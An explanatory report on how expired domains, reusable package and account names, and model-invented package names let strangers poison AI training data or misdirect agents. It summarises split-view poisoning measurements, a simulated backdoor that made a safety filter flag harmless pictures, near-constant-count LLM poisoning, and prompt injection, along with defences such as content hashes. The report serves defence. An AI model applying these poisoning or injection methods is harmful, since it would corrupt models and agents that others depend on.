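# Expired domains, invented package names and dead links as a route for attacks on AI systems

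## How a reference can point to a name nobody owns

AI systems depend on names that other people control. Training datasets list billions of web addresses, coding assistants recommend software packages by name, and AI agents fetch code and instructions from accounts their users have never heard of. Some of these names have since lapsed, and others never existed because a language model made them up. A stranger can often register such a name, for a few dollars or for nothing, and then decide what the AI system receives.

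The problem is older than language models. *Domain-Z*, by Lever, Walls and colleagues, counted abused expired domains a decade ago. AI has added a new source of wrong names and many programs that follow names without human supervision.

### What a reference fixes and what it leaves open

A reference is a name that a dataset, document, program or model output uses to point to something that can be fetched later. The reference fixes the name but not what it returns, which depends on a resolver, a service that takes a name and returns whatever its current owner has put there. For web addresses, the resolver is the domain name system (DNS), which translates a domain into a server's numerical address. For software, it is a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, which assigns names to packages and serves their files. For source code, it is a code host such as GitHub, where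 each repository (project) has a name that begins with the name of the account that owns it.

An ordinary lookup does not show that a name has changed owners. Dark Reading's *'Revival Hijack' on PyPI Disguises Malware With Legitimate File Names* describes a demonstration by the security company JFrog, whose researchers published an empty package on PyPI, deleted it, and published another under the same name from a different account. PyPI displayed the second package as a new version of the first.

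People nonetheless tend to read a list of addresses as if it were a list of contents. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains the mistake using pointers in the programming language C. The addresses are fixed pointers to values that can change at any time, but practitioners treat them as pointers to values that cannot change.

This matters for training AI models because some datasets consist almost entirely of web addresses. A large collection of text or images from the web may be too expensive to store, or too exposed to copyright and privacy claims, for its makers to distribute copies, so they publish the addresses instead. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. The images total several hundred terabytes, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download their own copy from those addresses.

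Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the model learns something the attacker chose. The model might misclassify one particular image, or acquire a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a certain trigger appears in the input. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough for some kinds of attack. Those experiments mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. Lapsed domains give attackers one way to alter it through split-view poisoning, in which a listed address serves later downloaders something different from what the dataset's makers saw.

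Agents face the same problem after training. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by fetching pages, running commands or installing software. It may also install skills, which are bundles of instructions and files for learning a task. If an agent fetches a program from a stranger and runs it, the program can do whatever the agent's permissions allow. A page with no code can also misdirect an agent that has access to files or a command line. The model receives its user's request and the page's contents as text in the same input, and it may treat a sentence on the page as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

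### How a name comes to have no owner

The first way is expiry. A domain's holder leases it, typically for a year or more at a time, and loses it if the fees go unpaid. For generic endings such as .com, the minimum procedure is set by the *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. The registrar, the company that sold the lease, must send reminders about a month and about a week before expiry, and another within five days afterwards. It may delete the registration at any time after expiry, and usually does so within 45 days, according to Lever and colleagues. For the next 30 days, only the former holder can recover the domain, for a fee of $70 to $200 or more, according to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025). Five days after this redemption period ends, anyone can register the domain. The whole process takes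 roughly five to eleven weeks. Country-code endings follow their own rules, and some have no redemption period.

Before deleting an expired domain, the registrar has to interrupt its normal operation, and the registry keeps it switched off throughout the redemption period, so that an owner who missed the emails will notice a dead website. This warning works reasonably well for a shop, but badly for a domain that only software contacts. Even an institution with technical staff can miss it. Lever and colleagues describe how Benedictine University relied on another organisation's domain for some of its DNS service. When that domain lapsed in 2012, the university's remaining servers kept everything running, which hid the warning. A search-marketing company then bought the domain, and traffic meant for the university intermittently went to an advertising site. The reminder emails can also fail,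 because some owners give a contact address on the domain that is about to stop working.

Lapsed domains find new owners in large numbers. In the first half of 2026, the network security company Infoblox counted about 50,400 re-registrations a day of previously dropped domains under generic endings, nearly 20% of all new registrations there. Most of these may be harmless, since investors buy old domains to resell them and security researchers buy some to keep them from people who would misuse them. Infoblox could not determine how many of the domains went into active use, so its figure measures how easily names change hands and is little evidence of abuse. The company also accidentally let one of its own internal domains lapse, and the new owner wanted $40,000 for it.

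Deletion and renaming are the second way a reference can end up pointing to a name nobody owns. Package names are free and go to whoever registers them first. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, trademark claims aside, the developer of a well-known project has no right to its name on PyPI if someone else has already taken it, even for a package hardly anyone uses. Packages need no approval before publication. PyPI blocks certain names in advance for security reasons, but it removes malware and empty packages that only hold a name after they are published. npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy also forbids squatting on names, though npm does not actively look for it.

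When an owner deletes a PyPI project, someone else can generally register its name. A PyPI administrator confirmed this in the forum thread *Are the names for deleted projects retained on pypi?*, with an exception for names that too closely resemble another project's. PyPI refuses any file whose name matches one from an earlier release, which gives some protection to programs that request an exact old version. JFrog's researchers found 120,000 removed packages whose names were open to reuse. About 22,000 of them had been active for months or had passed 100,000 downloads.

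Woodruff and Challande (2024), in *PEP 763*, compared 13 other package registries and found that nine prevented or tightly limited deletion by users, whereas PyPI did not restrict it. They proposed limiting most deletions to a 72-hour window, mainly because deletions break software, and said little about hijacking. The proposal ended in September 2025 without a decision on its merits, because participants in the discussion had concluded that Python's proposal process was probably the wrong place to set PyPI's policy.

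Renaming an account on a code host can have much the same effect as deleting a package. GitHub's *Username changes* page explains that anyone may claim the old username. GitHub redirects old repository links to the new location, but if the new holder of the username creates a repository with the same name as the original, the redirect stops and the old links lead to the new holder's code. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, GitHub permanently blocks reuse of the old combination of owner and repository name for busy projects, such as those with more than 100 clones (full copies downloaded by users) in the week before the change. A project that survives mainly as a link in old tutorials could easily have fewer clones than that. Skills stored under an owner's account name face the same kind of risk when the account changes.

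The third way requires no previous owner. Language models sometimes produce a plausible name for a package, repository or website that has never existed. Registering a package name that a model invented is called slopsquatting, and an invented web domain that nobody has registered is called a phantom domain. References to these names are not stale in the strict sense, because a stale reference was once correct and its target later lapsed, disappeared or changed hands. A dataset maker can record what an address served on the day of collection and compare later downloads against that record, but this check doesn't work for an invented name because there was never a good copy to record.

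### Why a stranger inherits trust

Lever and colleagues introduced the term residual trust for the reputation that a domain's next owner inherits without anyone deciding to transfer it. The idea also applies to packages and accounts, because people and programs keep trusting a name after its owner has given it up.

Their most alarming example concerns Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system. Someone ran an unofficial server offering multimedia programs for Debian. Blogs and how-to articles recommended it, and many users added its address to the list from which their computers fetch updates. Debian's maintainers did not want the site to look official, and after discussions with them the operator moved it to a different domain. The old domain eventually expired, and someone unknown to the Debian community registered it. The new holder could then offer updates, including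 updates to the core of the operating system, to every machine that still listed the old address. Cryptographic signatures protected users who had set them up and heeded the warnings, but many people had just followed instructions from the web to get a video player working. Debian's maintainers had to ask users to remove the address by hand.

The same study shows roughly how often people exploited such openings before language models existed. In six years of data starting in 2009, the researchers found 27,758 domains that had expired and changed hands before they appeared on public blacklists, 8.7% of all blacklisted domains. They saw 784 cases from 2009 to 2012 and more than 9,000 in 2014 alone. They also counted 238,279 expired domains that malware contacted after they were re-registered, but this is weaker evidence because contact from malware only suggests that the new owner was malicious.

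Old references can stay inactive for years and still work. Infoblox describes a domain that a marketing service had used to deliver content to other companies' web pages. The domain expired after a larger company bought the startup that ran the service. Major media sites, apparently without noticing, still had the dead addresses in their pages in February 2026, when a criminal group bought the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

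An expired domain can also expose packages whose own names never lapsed. A PyPI account is tied to an email address, and the address to a domain. Whoever buys the lapsed domain can receive the account's mail, including a password-reset link, and may gain control of its packages. PyPI reports that this happened to at least one project in 2022. Accounts active since the start of 2024 must have a second login factor, which makes the takeover much harder, but dormant accounts may lack one. Between early June and mid-August 2025, PyPI stopped trusting more than 1,800 email addresses because their domains had entered the expiry process.

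An invented name has no earlier owner whose reputation could carry over, so the trust comes from the model. A developer who has had fifty good answers from a coding assistant has little reason to suspect the package name in the fifty-first, and an agent that installs the package itself may do so without involving a developer. The attacker still benefits from somebody else's credibility, as with a name that had an earlier owner.

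Two older attacks are easily confused with this one. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a slight misspelling of a popular name to catch people who mistype it. The correct name still exists and still belongs to its rightful owner. Dependency confusion targets companies that keep private packages on an internal registry. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, a badly configured installer may fetch the public one. The reference is correct and the private package is real, but the installer looks in the wrong place. The security researcher Alex Birsan made this technique public in February 2021, after using it to run code inside more than 35 companies.

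### Four conditions for an attack

An unclaimed name is harmless by itself. Every attack of this type needs four things:

1. Something emits or keeps the reference. A dataset retains an old address, say, or a model writes a nonexistent package into its answer.
2. A stranger can register the name.
3. A program or person follows the reference without checking who is now behind it.
4. What comes back can do harm, because a computer runs it, a model trains on it, or an agent or a person acts on it.

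Removing any one of these conditions is enough to stop the attack. The makers of the image editor Gimp once let their domain lapse, but users noticed the outage and the project recovered the domain during the grace period, before the second condition could hold. GitHub removes the same condition by permanently retiring the names of busy repositories. Debian's signatures removed the third condition for people who used them.

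In JFrog's work on PyPI, only the last condition was missing. Its researchers claimed the most popular deleted names before attackers could and published empty packages under them, with version numbers chosen so that existing users would not receive them as updates. According to Dark Reading, the empty packages still drew nearly 200,000 downloads in three months. Mirrors and security scanners also download packages, so the number of potential victims is lower. JFrog's count of 22,000 notable free names establishes only the second condition, and the downloads are the evidence that old references were still in use and that something was still following them.

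## Expired domains in training datasets

The best-measured way for an expired domain to reach an AI system is through datasets of captioned images, which their makers publish as tables of captions and web addresses. In 2022 and 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured how many of the listed domains had expired, what it would cost to take them over, and how many people were still downloading from them. Nobody appears to have repeated the count since, so the figures describe the web as it was then.

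### Why the pictures stay where they are

DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023 with 12.8 billion rows, is one of the largest public examples. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's makers started from snapshots of the web taken between 2014 and 2022 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages. They extracted image addresses and the descriptions that page authors had attached, downloaded 16.8 billion pictures, and filtered out offensive material and overlaps with test sets. They published the table without the pictures, along with a script that downloads them.

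So the makers once had the pictures and chose not to distribute them. Much smaller collections do the same. Incidents1M, a labelled image set with fewer than two million addresses, was released as a list of those addresses because of copyright and bandwidth, according to *Theia* (2026), which describes an effort to rebuild part of the set. Releasing a list also leaves responsibility for the images with the websites that host them. Hong and colleagues report that when someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team answered that the hosting website was responsible, since the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images".

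### Two dates for every picture

Every row therefore has two dates. The collection time is when the makers fetched the picture and decided to keep the row. The download time is when somebody else fetches the picture for training, perhaps years later. Split-view poisoning becomes possible if the domain changes hands between the two.

The inequality determines who is at risk. A laboratory that downloaded its copy before *a* keeps the original picture, while anyone who downloads after *a* gets whatever the new owner serves, for as long as the owner renews the domain. The attacker needs to know only the dataset's published list, and doesn't have to break into a server or guess when anyone will download the data. Two groups can therefore report training on the same named dataset when they used different data.

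If *a* comes before *t*, the makers also see the new owner's picture, and the two views match. This could have happened in CommonPool, where some captions come from crawls as old as 2014 and the makers fetched the pictures afterwards. If a domain changed hands in between, the makers would have recorded the new owner's picture as the original.

The attacker cannot change the caption, because it is stored in the published table and only the picture is loaded from the expired domain. In earlier poisoning experiments on this type of model, the attacker could choose both, so it was unclear whether controlling the picture alone would do much harm.

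### Counting the lapsed domains

Carlini and colleagues began with ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images, and later added three that had appeared after the first version of their paper. They called a domain *expired* if the domain name system had no record of it. To rule out temporary faults, they looked up every domain from two distant data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and required all four lookups to fail. They called an expired domain *buyable* if at least one registrar also offered it for sale in August 2022. They excluded domains that registrars advertised but speculators already owned, because buying those tends to be slow and expensive.

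The table below gives their results. The $1,000 column assumes a buyer who buys the domains with the most images per dollar first, until the money is spent. The figures in the last two columns are lower bounds. The download figure for Conceptual 12M comes from slides for a talk on the work of Carlini and colleagues.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
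|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
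| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | – |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | – |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |

Because the datasets differ greatly in size, a smaller percentage can mean far more images. The 6.48% of PubFig is fewer than 4,000 images, while 0.71% of LAION-400M is about 2.9 million and 1.51% of COYO-700M is about 11 million.

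Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison. The face collections, which are the oldest and have decayed the most, fit this pattern, but the relationship is weaker among the other datasets. COYO-700M had a larger share of its images on expired domains than CC-3M, which is four years older. Where the makers found their images probably matters too.

The expired column also omits domains that had lapsed but been re-registered by 2022, because those domains have a record again. It covers only domains that were still available to buy, so it understates how many pictures were on domains that had changed hands.

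A dataset can contain expired domains on the day it is released. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on its release date, 30 August 2022, and found that for $1,000 they could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures, or roughly 750,000 images. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains collected earliest to expire before release.

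At July 2023 prices, the domains behind 0.01% of a dataset cost less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that share is about 40,000 images. An attacker would have to keep renewing the domains to affect later downloads, but almost anyone could afford to do so.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity protection, such as a published content hash against which a downloader can check each file. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacked this protection.

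### Who was still downloading

An attacker who buys an expired domain listed in an old dataset can only affect people who have yet to download the images. To find out whether people still download such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of the ten original datasets, the three with the most pictures and three chosen at random. They logged the requests that arrived over twelve months from August 2022. Their server answered every image request with "not found", which makes downloading programs skip the row, as they would if nobody owned the domain. On the home page, they explained the study and offered to return the domain to anyone who had let it lapse by accident, but nobody accepted.

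The researchers' domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from web crawlers and other visitors with no interest in the datasets. The researchers therefore counted an IP address as having downloaded a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed pictures. For CC-3M, 2,401 IP addresses a month requested images. Only 64 met both conditions, but they sent 28,000 of the 51,000 requests.

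Two more details make the traffic hard to explain any other way. The requests mostly arrived in the same random order as the dataset's list. About 77% of the traffic also carried an identifying label built into img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such lists.

Over six months, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because their tests missed teams that split a download across many machines and anyone who downloaded only part of a list. People mostly use the largest LAION lists to make smaller ones, which may be why the researchers counted so few complete downloads of them. The logs don't record what people did with the files, so the count doesn't show how many models were trained on them.

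### Training a model on swapped pictures

The researchers tested the effect on a model by swapping pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M. They trained a CLIP-type model, which turns pictures and text into vectors (lists of numbers) and learns to give matching pairs similar vectors. Such a model can label a picture that wasn't in its training data. It assigns the label whose vector makes the smallest angle with the picture's vector.

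An attacker doesn't need to control the captions, because in a list of 400 million rows, many already contain whatever word the attacker wants. For one target, the researchers chose a single picture unrelated to a label such as "apple". They found 1,000 rows whose captions included the word and whose domains were for sale, and put the picture in all of them. Training on these genuine captions pulled the picture's vector towards the word.

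They did this for ten labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of object categories. For ten other harmless pictures, they used rows that the dataset's metadata marked as unsafe, to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat the pictures as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Because training is expensive, they ran all twenty attacks in one model. The model gave six of the first ten pictures the intended wrong label, and the filter wrongly flagged nine of the other ten.

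Each target took 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. For $60 a year, an attacker could buy 40,000 pictures, while all twenty targets together needed at most 20,000. This comparison somewhat understates the cost, because the $60 buys the cheapest pictures whatever their captions say, whereas the simulation needed captions with particular content. The researchers allowed up to $1,000 for each group of ten targets.

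The success rates are rough because they come from a single model and ten targets in each group. Each attack also repeated one picture a thousand times, so a trainer who removed duplicate images after downloading would probably have weakened it. The filter test made the filter block harmless pictures, but the researchers did not try to get unsafe pictures past it. Still, the simulation showed that controlling the pictures, without the captions, was enough to change what the model learned.

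### The search for real attacks

Because the vulnerability had existed for years, Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had exploited it. They searched for domains whose images had changed since the dataset's release and which had also changed owner. They took the last purchase date from public registration records.

The researchers had the original image files for CC-3M. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that fitted the pattern. It belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded CC-3M at that point could have received advertisements under old captions. This is a split view of sorts, but the owner presumably wanted advertising money and may never have heard of the dataset. When the researchers used a stricter comparison that counted any changed byte, they found two more domains. Both still belonged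 to their original owners, who had re-encoded their images and let their domain records lapse for a while.

For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the November 2021 release with copies they downloaded in April and August 2022, and found no domain that fitted the pattern of an attack. Attacks were hard to spot because so many pictures had changed for innocent reasons. By August, 183 million pictures, about 45% of the dataset, differed measurably from the originals, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed picture. The researchers sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. Many still had their original owners or were up for sale, and none looked malicious.

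This is decent evidence against large, careless attacks on those two datasets, but the searches could have missed a small one. The CC-3M search skipped domains with ten pictures or fewer. For LAION-400M, the researchers had only CLIP vectors of the original pictures, so they could have missed a picture altered without changing its vector much. The sample covered perhaps one in a thousand of the domains with changes. A new owner who swapped pictures and restored them between two of the three dates would have gone undetected. The LAION comparison also ended in August 2022, before the paper made this kind of attack widely known.

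### Image lists since 2023

No confirmed attack through a lapsed domain in a training dataset has come to light since then. There also seems to be no newer count of expired or re-registered domains in any image or text dataset. Infoblox's figures on re-registered domains cover the web as a whole, and nobody appears to have checked how many of those names occur in training lists.

People still download from such lists on a large scale. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote in 2025, the DataComp datasets had 2.2 million recorded downloads, including half a million in October 2024. Those downloads are copies of the tables, and many may never have led anyone to fetch a picture. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) gives more direct evidence, reporting a download of DataComp images that had processed 372 million of 941 million addresses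 by 3 April 2026. The gap between *t* and *t′* for those pictures was about three years or more.

The lists are also decaying. *LEMoN* (2024), a study of how to detect wrong captions, used a DataComp subset of 12.8 million pictures. Only 9.96 million were still available on 14 November 2024, a loss of 22% in about a year and a half. The study also reports captions that had become wrong because the picture at the address had changed.

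The 22% is not the share that a stranger could take over, because sites delete pages without giving up their domains and many servers now block automated downloads. It also leaves out links whose domains already have a hostile new owner, since that owner's server would return an intact picture. The downloader in *Theia* rejects incomplete files and error pages returned in place of images, then replaces each dead link with another address from the list. These checks would not stop an intact picture from a stranger.

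### Crawled snapshots

Most training text comes from saved copies of web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) explains that Common Crawl has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan as an archive of the pages themselves. Many language-model datasets are filtered versions of these archives. Each archive keeps the content as it was at crawl time, so everyone who downloads it gets the same text, even if a page's domain has since expired.

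For datasets distributed as snapshots, the risk comes at the next crawl. If a stranger holds the domain when the crawler returns, the new archive records the stranger's page as the site's content for that date. Carlini and colleagues point out that a general web crawl has no trusted original to check the page against. An attacker is less certain of getting into a snapshot than into an image list, where the addresses people will fetch are known in advance. But the snapshot keeps the page permanently, even after the attacker gives up the domain, whereas control over an image list's address ends with the lease. The same paper describes a related attack on Wikipedia that doesn't require an expired domain. Someone edits an article shortly before a scheduled snapshot, which preserves the edit after moderators have reversed it.

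A page on a re-registered domain is less certain to enter a training dataset, because the crawler has to visit it and the dataset's filters have to keep it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for text that outsiders plant in public comment sections at about 0.13% of Common Crawl pages. The owner of a re-registered domain controls the whole page and would face different odds, which nobody seems to have estimated.

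Low odds are less reassuring if an attacker doesn't need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed percentage is necessary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase.

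A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, even though the largest had been trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a task.

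If the pattern holds more widely, the number of pictures or pages a buyer controls is a better guide to risk than the percentages in the table of datasets. A lapsed domain with a few hundred pages would then matter as much to a dataset of a trillion words as to one of a billion. But the experiment used text models, so its results cannot be applied directly to captioned images. Souly and colleagues also did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they put the documents into the training data themselves and did not have to get them past a crawler or filter. In a smaller test with a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

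Graf and colleagues have since studied how instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, affects a milder kind of poisoning, in which planted comments favoured one company over a competitor. After tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million. That is mildly encouraging, though a preference between two brands may not behave like a backdoor with a trigger phrase.

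*Scam2Prompt* (2025) found 2,029 malicious domains that four models from three companies all included in their output. The study takes this overlap as a sign that malicious pages are common enough on the web to end up in everyone's training data. It is unknown whether any of the domains once had an honest owner.

The closest thing to a confirmed case of deliberate poisoning did not involve an expired domain either. Some opponents of AI run services that feed crawlers junk or subtly false text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's scans for the first half of 2026. Only 14 came from a service designed to poison models. Most of the others came from Nepenthes, a program that wastes crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless series of linked pages of generated nonsense.

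Zhang and colleagues then searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. Two crawls from 2025 had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and one passed the filters into FineWeb. FineWeb's language filter rated that page as English with 98.5% confidence.

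## Protecting training pipelines from changed content

FineWeb's filter could evaluate a page only by how its text read, because nobody had an earlier, trusted copy to compare it with. By contrast, people who compile an image list once had every picture on it, so they can publish a fingerprint of each one. Anyone who downloads a picture later can use its fingerprint to check that the file hasn't changed.

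### Exact fingerprints

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every byte of a file. When a dataset's makers collect a picture, they compute its hash and store it with the picture's address and caption. Anyone who later downloads the picture from that address, perhaps years afterwards, computes the hash again and discards the picture if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues propose this as the main defence against split-view poisoning. They recommend SHA-256, and nobody knows how to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

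The new owner of a lapsed domain can still serve anything, but the downloader keeps a picture only if it matches the original. This check doesn't depend on who owns the domain or why the picture changed, so it also covers hacked websites.

The hashes help only if the published table is trustworthy. An intruder in the maintainer's systems could change the hashes along with the addresses, or give different tables to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording the tables in a public log, modelled on certificate transparency, a system in which issuers of website certificates publicly log each certificate so that others can spot false ones.

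The larger problem is that websites often change their pictures for ordinary reasons. They re-encode, crop or resize them, or upload sharper versions, and any of these changes produces a different hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC-3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. When they fetched the same 3.3 million addresses in 2023, 2.9 million still returned a picture, but only 1.1 million of those pictures had the same hash as before.

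A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million surviving pictures, about 62%, and left a third of the original dataset. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since the search for real attacks on CC-3M found only one domain with a new owner. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled roughly 2,600 of the pictures in 2022. Even if that attacker had replaced them all, the check would have discarded nearly 700 other changed pictures for each poisoned one.

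Losing some of those pictures may not matter, since their captions no longer fit them. But the other losses may be uneven across websites, because a site that moves to a new image format tends to convert all its pictures at once, and the dataset then loses all of them.

Within nine months of LAION-400M's release, 45% of its pictures had changed, and a strict check would presumably have rejected them. A company with billions of rows to choose from might accept that loss, but a researcher trying to reproduce an experiment on a particular dataset probably would not.

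Hash checks discard much less data when the host keeps its files fixed. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) collected 37 releases of battery measurements, most of them from research repositories such as Zenodo. The hosts had published checksums for 5,935 files and for another 109 files inside archives, and every file matched its checksum.

### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash describes what a picture looks like instead of the exact bytes in its file. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting waste in photographs, uses a common version to find repeated images. This version shrinks each picture to a small greyscale copy, uses a discrete cosine transform to separate the copy into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and derives a 64-bit value from them. A resized or re-encoded copy usually gets the same value even though its file is different.

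Checking CC-3M with a perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would probably have kept many of the 1.8 million changed pictures. An exact hash catches every change but raises many false alarms. A perceptual hash raises fewer, but an attacker can exploit its tolerance by designing a change that it misses. Researchers have already altered pictures to fool such hashes, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashing would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

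A perceptual hash check would still catch careless changes. It would have caught the speculator who answered every CC-3M request with an advertisement, because the advertisement looked nothing like the original pictures. It would also have blocked the original form of the simulated attack on LAION-400M, which replaced the images in a thousand unrelated rows with the same picture. An attacker who knew about the check would have to make each replacement resemble a different original closely enough to produce a similar hash. Carlini and colleagues leave it to later research to determine how much protection such looser checks give.

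### Keeping the original pictures

The most direct solution is to distribute the pictures themselves, as the makers of the older image collection YFCC100M did. According to the documentation of Beaumont's *img2dataset*, the most popular downloader, ten machines fetched LAION-5B's 5.8 billion pictures in seven days, and they took up 240 terabytes. A large laboratory can store that much, but a non-profit may struggle to serve it to everyone who asks.

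Copyright and privacy are harder to deal with. LAION downloaded the pictures to compute their CLIP vectors and then discarded them, according to its *Questions, answered*, which directs anyone who needs the pictures to img2dataset. A central copy would also keep a private photograph in circulation after the original website had taken it down. *TreeOfLife-200M*, a collection of images of living things, gives another reason for publishing instructions and metadata instead of the images, which is to let the organisations that supplied the images track how people use them.

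A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by keeping a private copy, but this does not protect the next laboratory that downloads the list.

A downloader could also fetch each picture from a public web archive, using a copy saved around the collection date. A new domain owner cannot change that copy. Combined with a published hash, this could recover pictures that a strict check would otherwise drop, since the archive may have the old file that the website has since re-encoded. However, Common Crawl mostly saves pages without their pictures. Other archives save some images but miss many, and a copy made after the domain changed owners is useless. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of a large image list an archive could supply, and img2dataset has no option to fetch from one.

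### Checking the owner or asking for a second source

A pipeline could instead ignore harmless edits and check whether someone registered the domain anew after the collection date, since that is what makes this attack possible. Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks this way, looking for domains whose pictures had changed and whose public registration record showed a later purchase.

Among CC-3M domains with more than ten pictures, the two tests together flagged only three, two of which were false alarms. A filter that dropped only pictures that failed both tests would therefore have removed almost nothing from CC-3M, compared with 62% for the strict check. The filter still needs a hash or an original copy to compare files exactly, but a trainer could also drop every re-registered domain without looking at its pictures, which would remove some harmless material along with any poisoned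 pictures.

This check seems to offer the most protection for the effort against lapsed domains, although Carlini and colleagues used it as a research method and did not propose it as a defence. It does nothing about hacked websites, and it may miss a domain sold without lapsing, because the original creation date can stay in place. Registration records are also incomplete, and their operators limit how fast anyone can query them. This is a problem for large datasets such as LAION-400M, which uses 5.6 million domains. The check has to run close to the time of the download, because a domain may change owners in between.

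Carlini and colleagues mention another approach for web data in general: accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need to control enough sites to meet that requirement. However, this rule would discard much useful data, because much of what is useful on the web appears in only one place. It also conflicts with ordinary data cleaning, which removes repeated items and with them the evidence that sites agree. *BaRA* (2026), an agent that collects images and videos from the web, removes duplicates only within a site, so repetitions across sites can still be counted.

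### What datasets and download tools do

The table, based on the survey by Carlini and colleagues, shows which image lists came with a hash of each image. The survey lists OBELICS under its earlier spelling, OBELISC.

| Datasets | Hash of the picture |
|---|---|
| FaceScrub, PubFig | Exact hash before the researchers' disclosure |
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi, LAION-1B-nolang | Exact hash added after the disclosure |
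| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash only |
| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELICS | None, although released after the first version of the paper |

LAION-5B already had hashes before the disclosure, but its makers had computed them from the text of each image's URL and caption. Those hashes would have stayed the same even if the image at that URL had changed, though they could easily be mistaken for a check on the image itself.

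Publishing hashes also achieves little if downloaders don't check them. FaceScrub and PubFig had no official downloader, so Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but the PubFig script required the user to run a separate program.

For the larger lists, img2dataset is by far the most important tool. Carlini and colleagues added an option to it that compares each picture with a published hash. According to the documentation for version 1.47.0, this option is off by default, and users who turn it on must name the column that contains the hashes. Beaumont recommends it to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected pictures are still good.

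By default, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of each file it receives and saves it without checking it. Someone who downloaded a dataset this way can later compare the saved hashes with the maintainer's, provided both were made with the same function. LAION (2024) describes the image hashes for LAION-5B as MD5, an older function, whereas Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256 for all six datasets. A user with saved SHA-256 hashes and a list of MD5 hashes would have to download the images again, because img2dataset normally resizes and re-encodes images before storing them, which changes their hashes.

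*Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends SHA-256 and notes that MD5 is weaker but remains popular because it is faster. MD5's weakness matters less for lapsed domains, because the buyer of a domain would have to make a file with the same hash as an existing image, while the practical attacks on MD5 create both matching files together.

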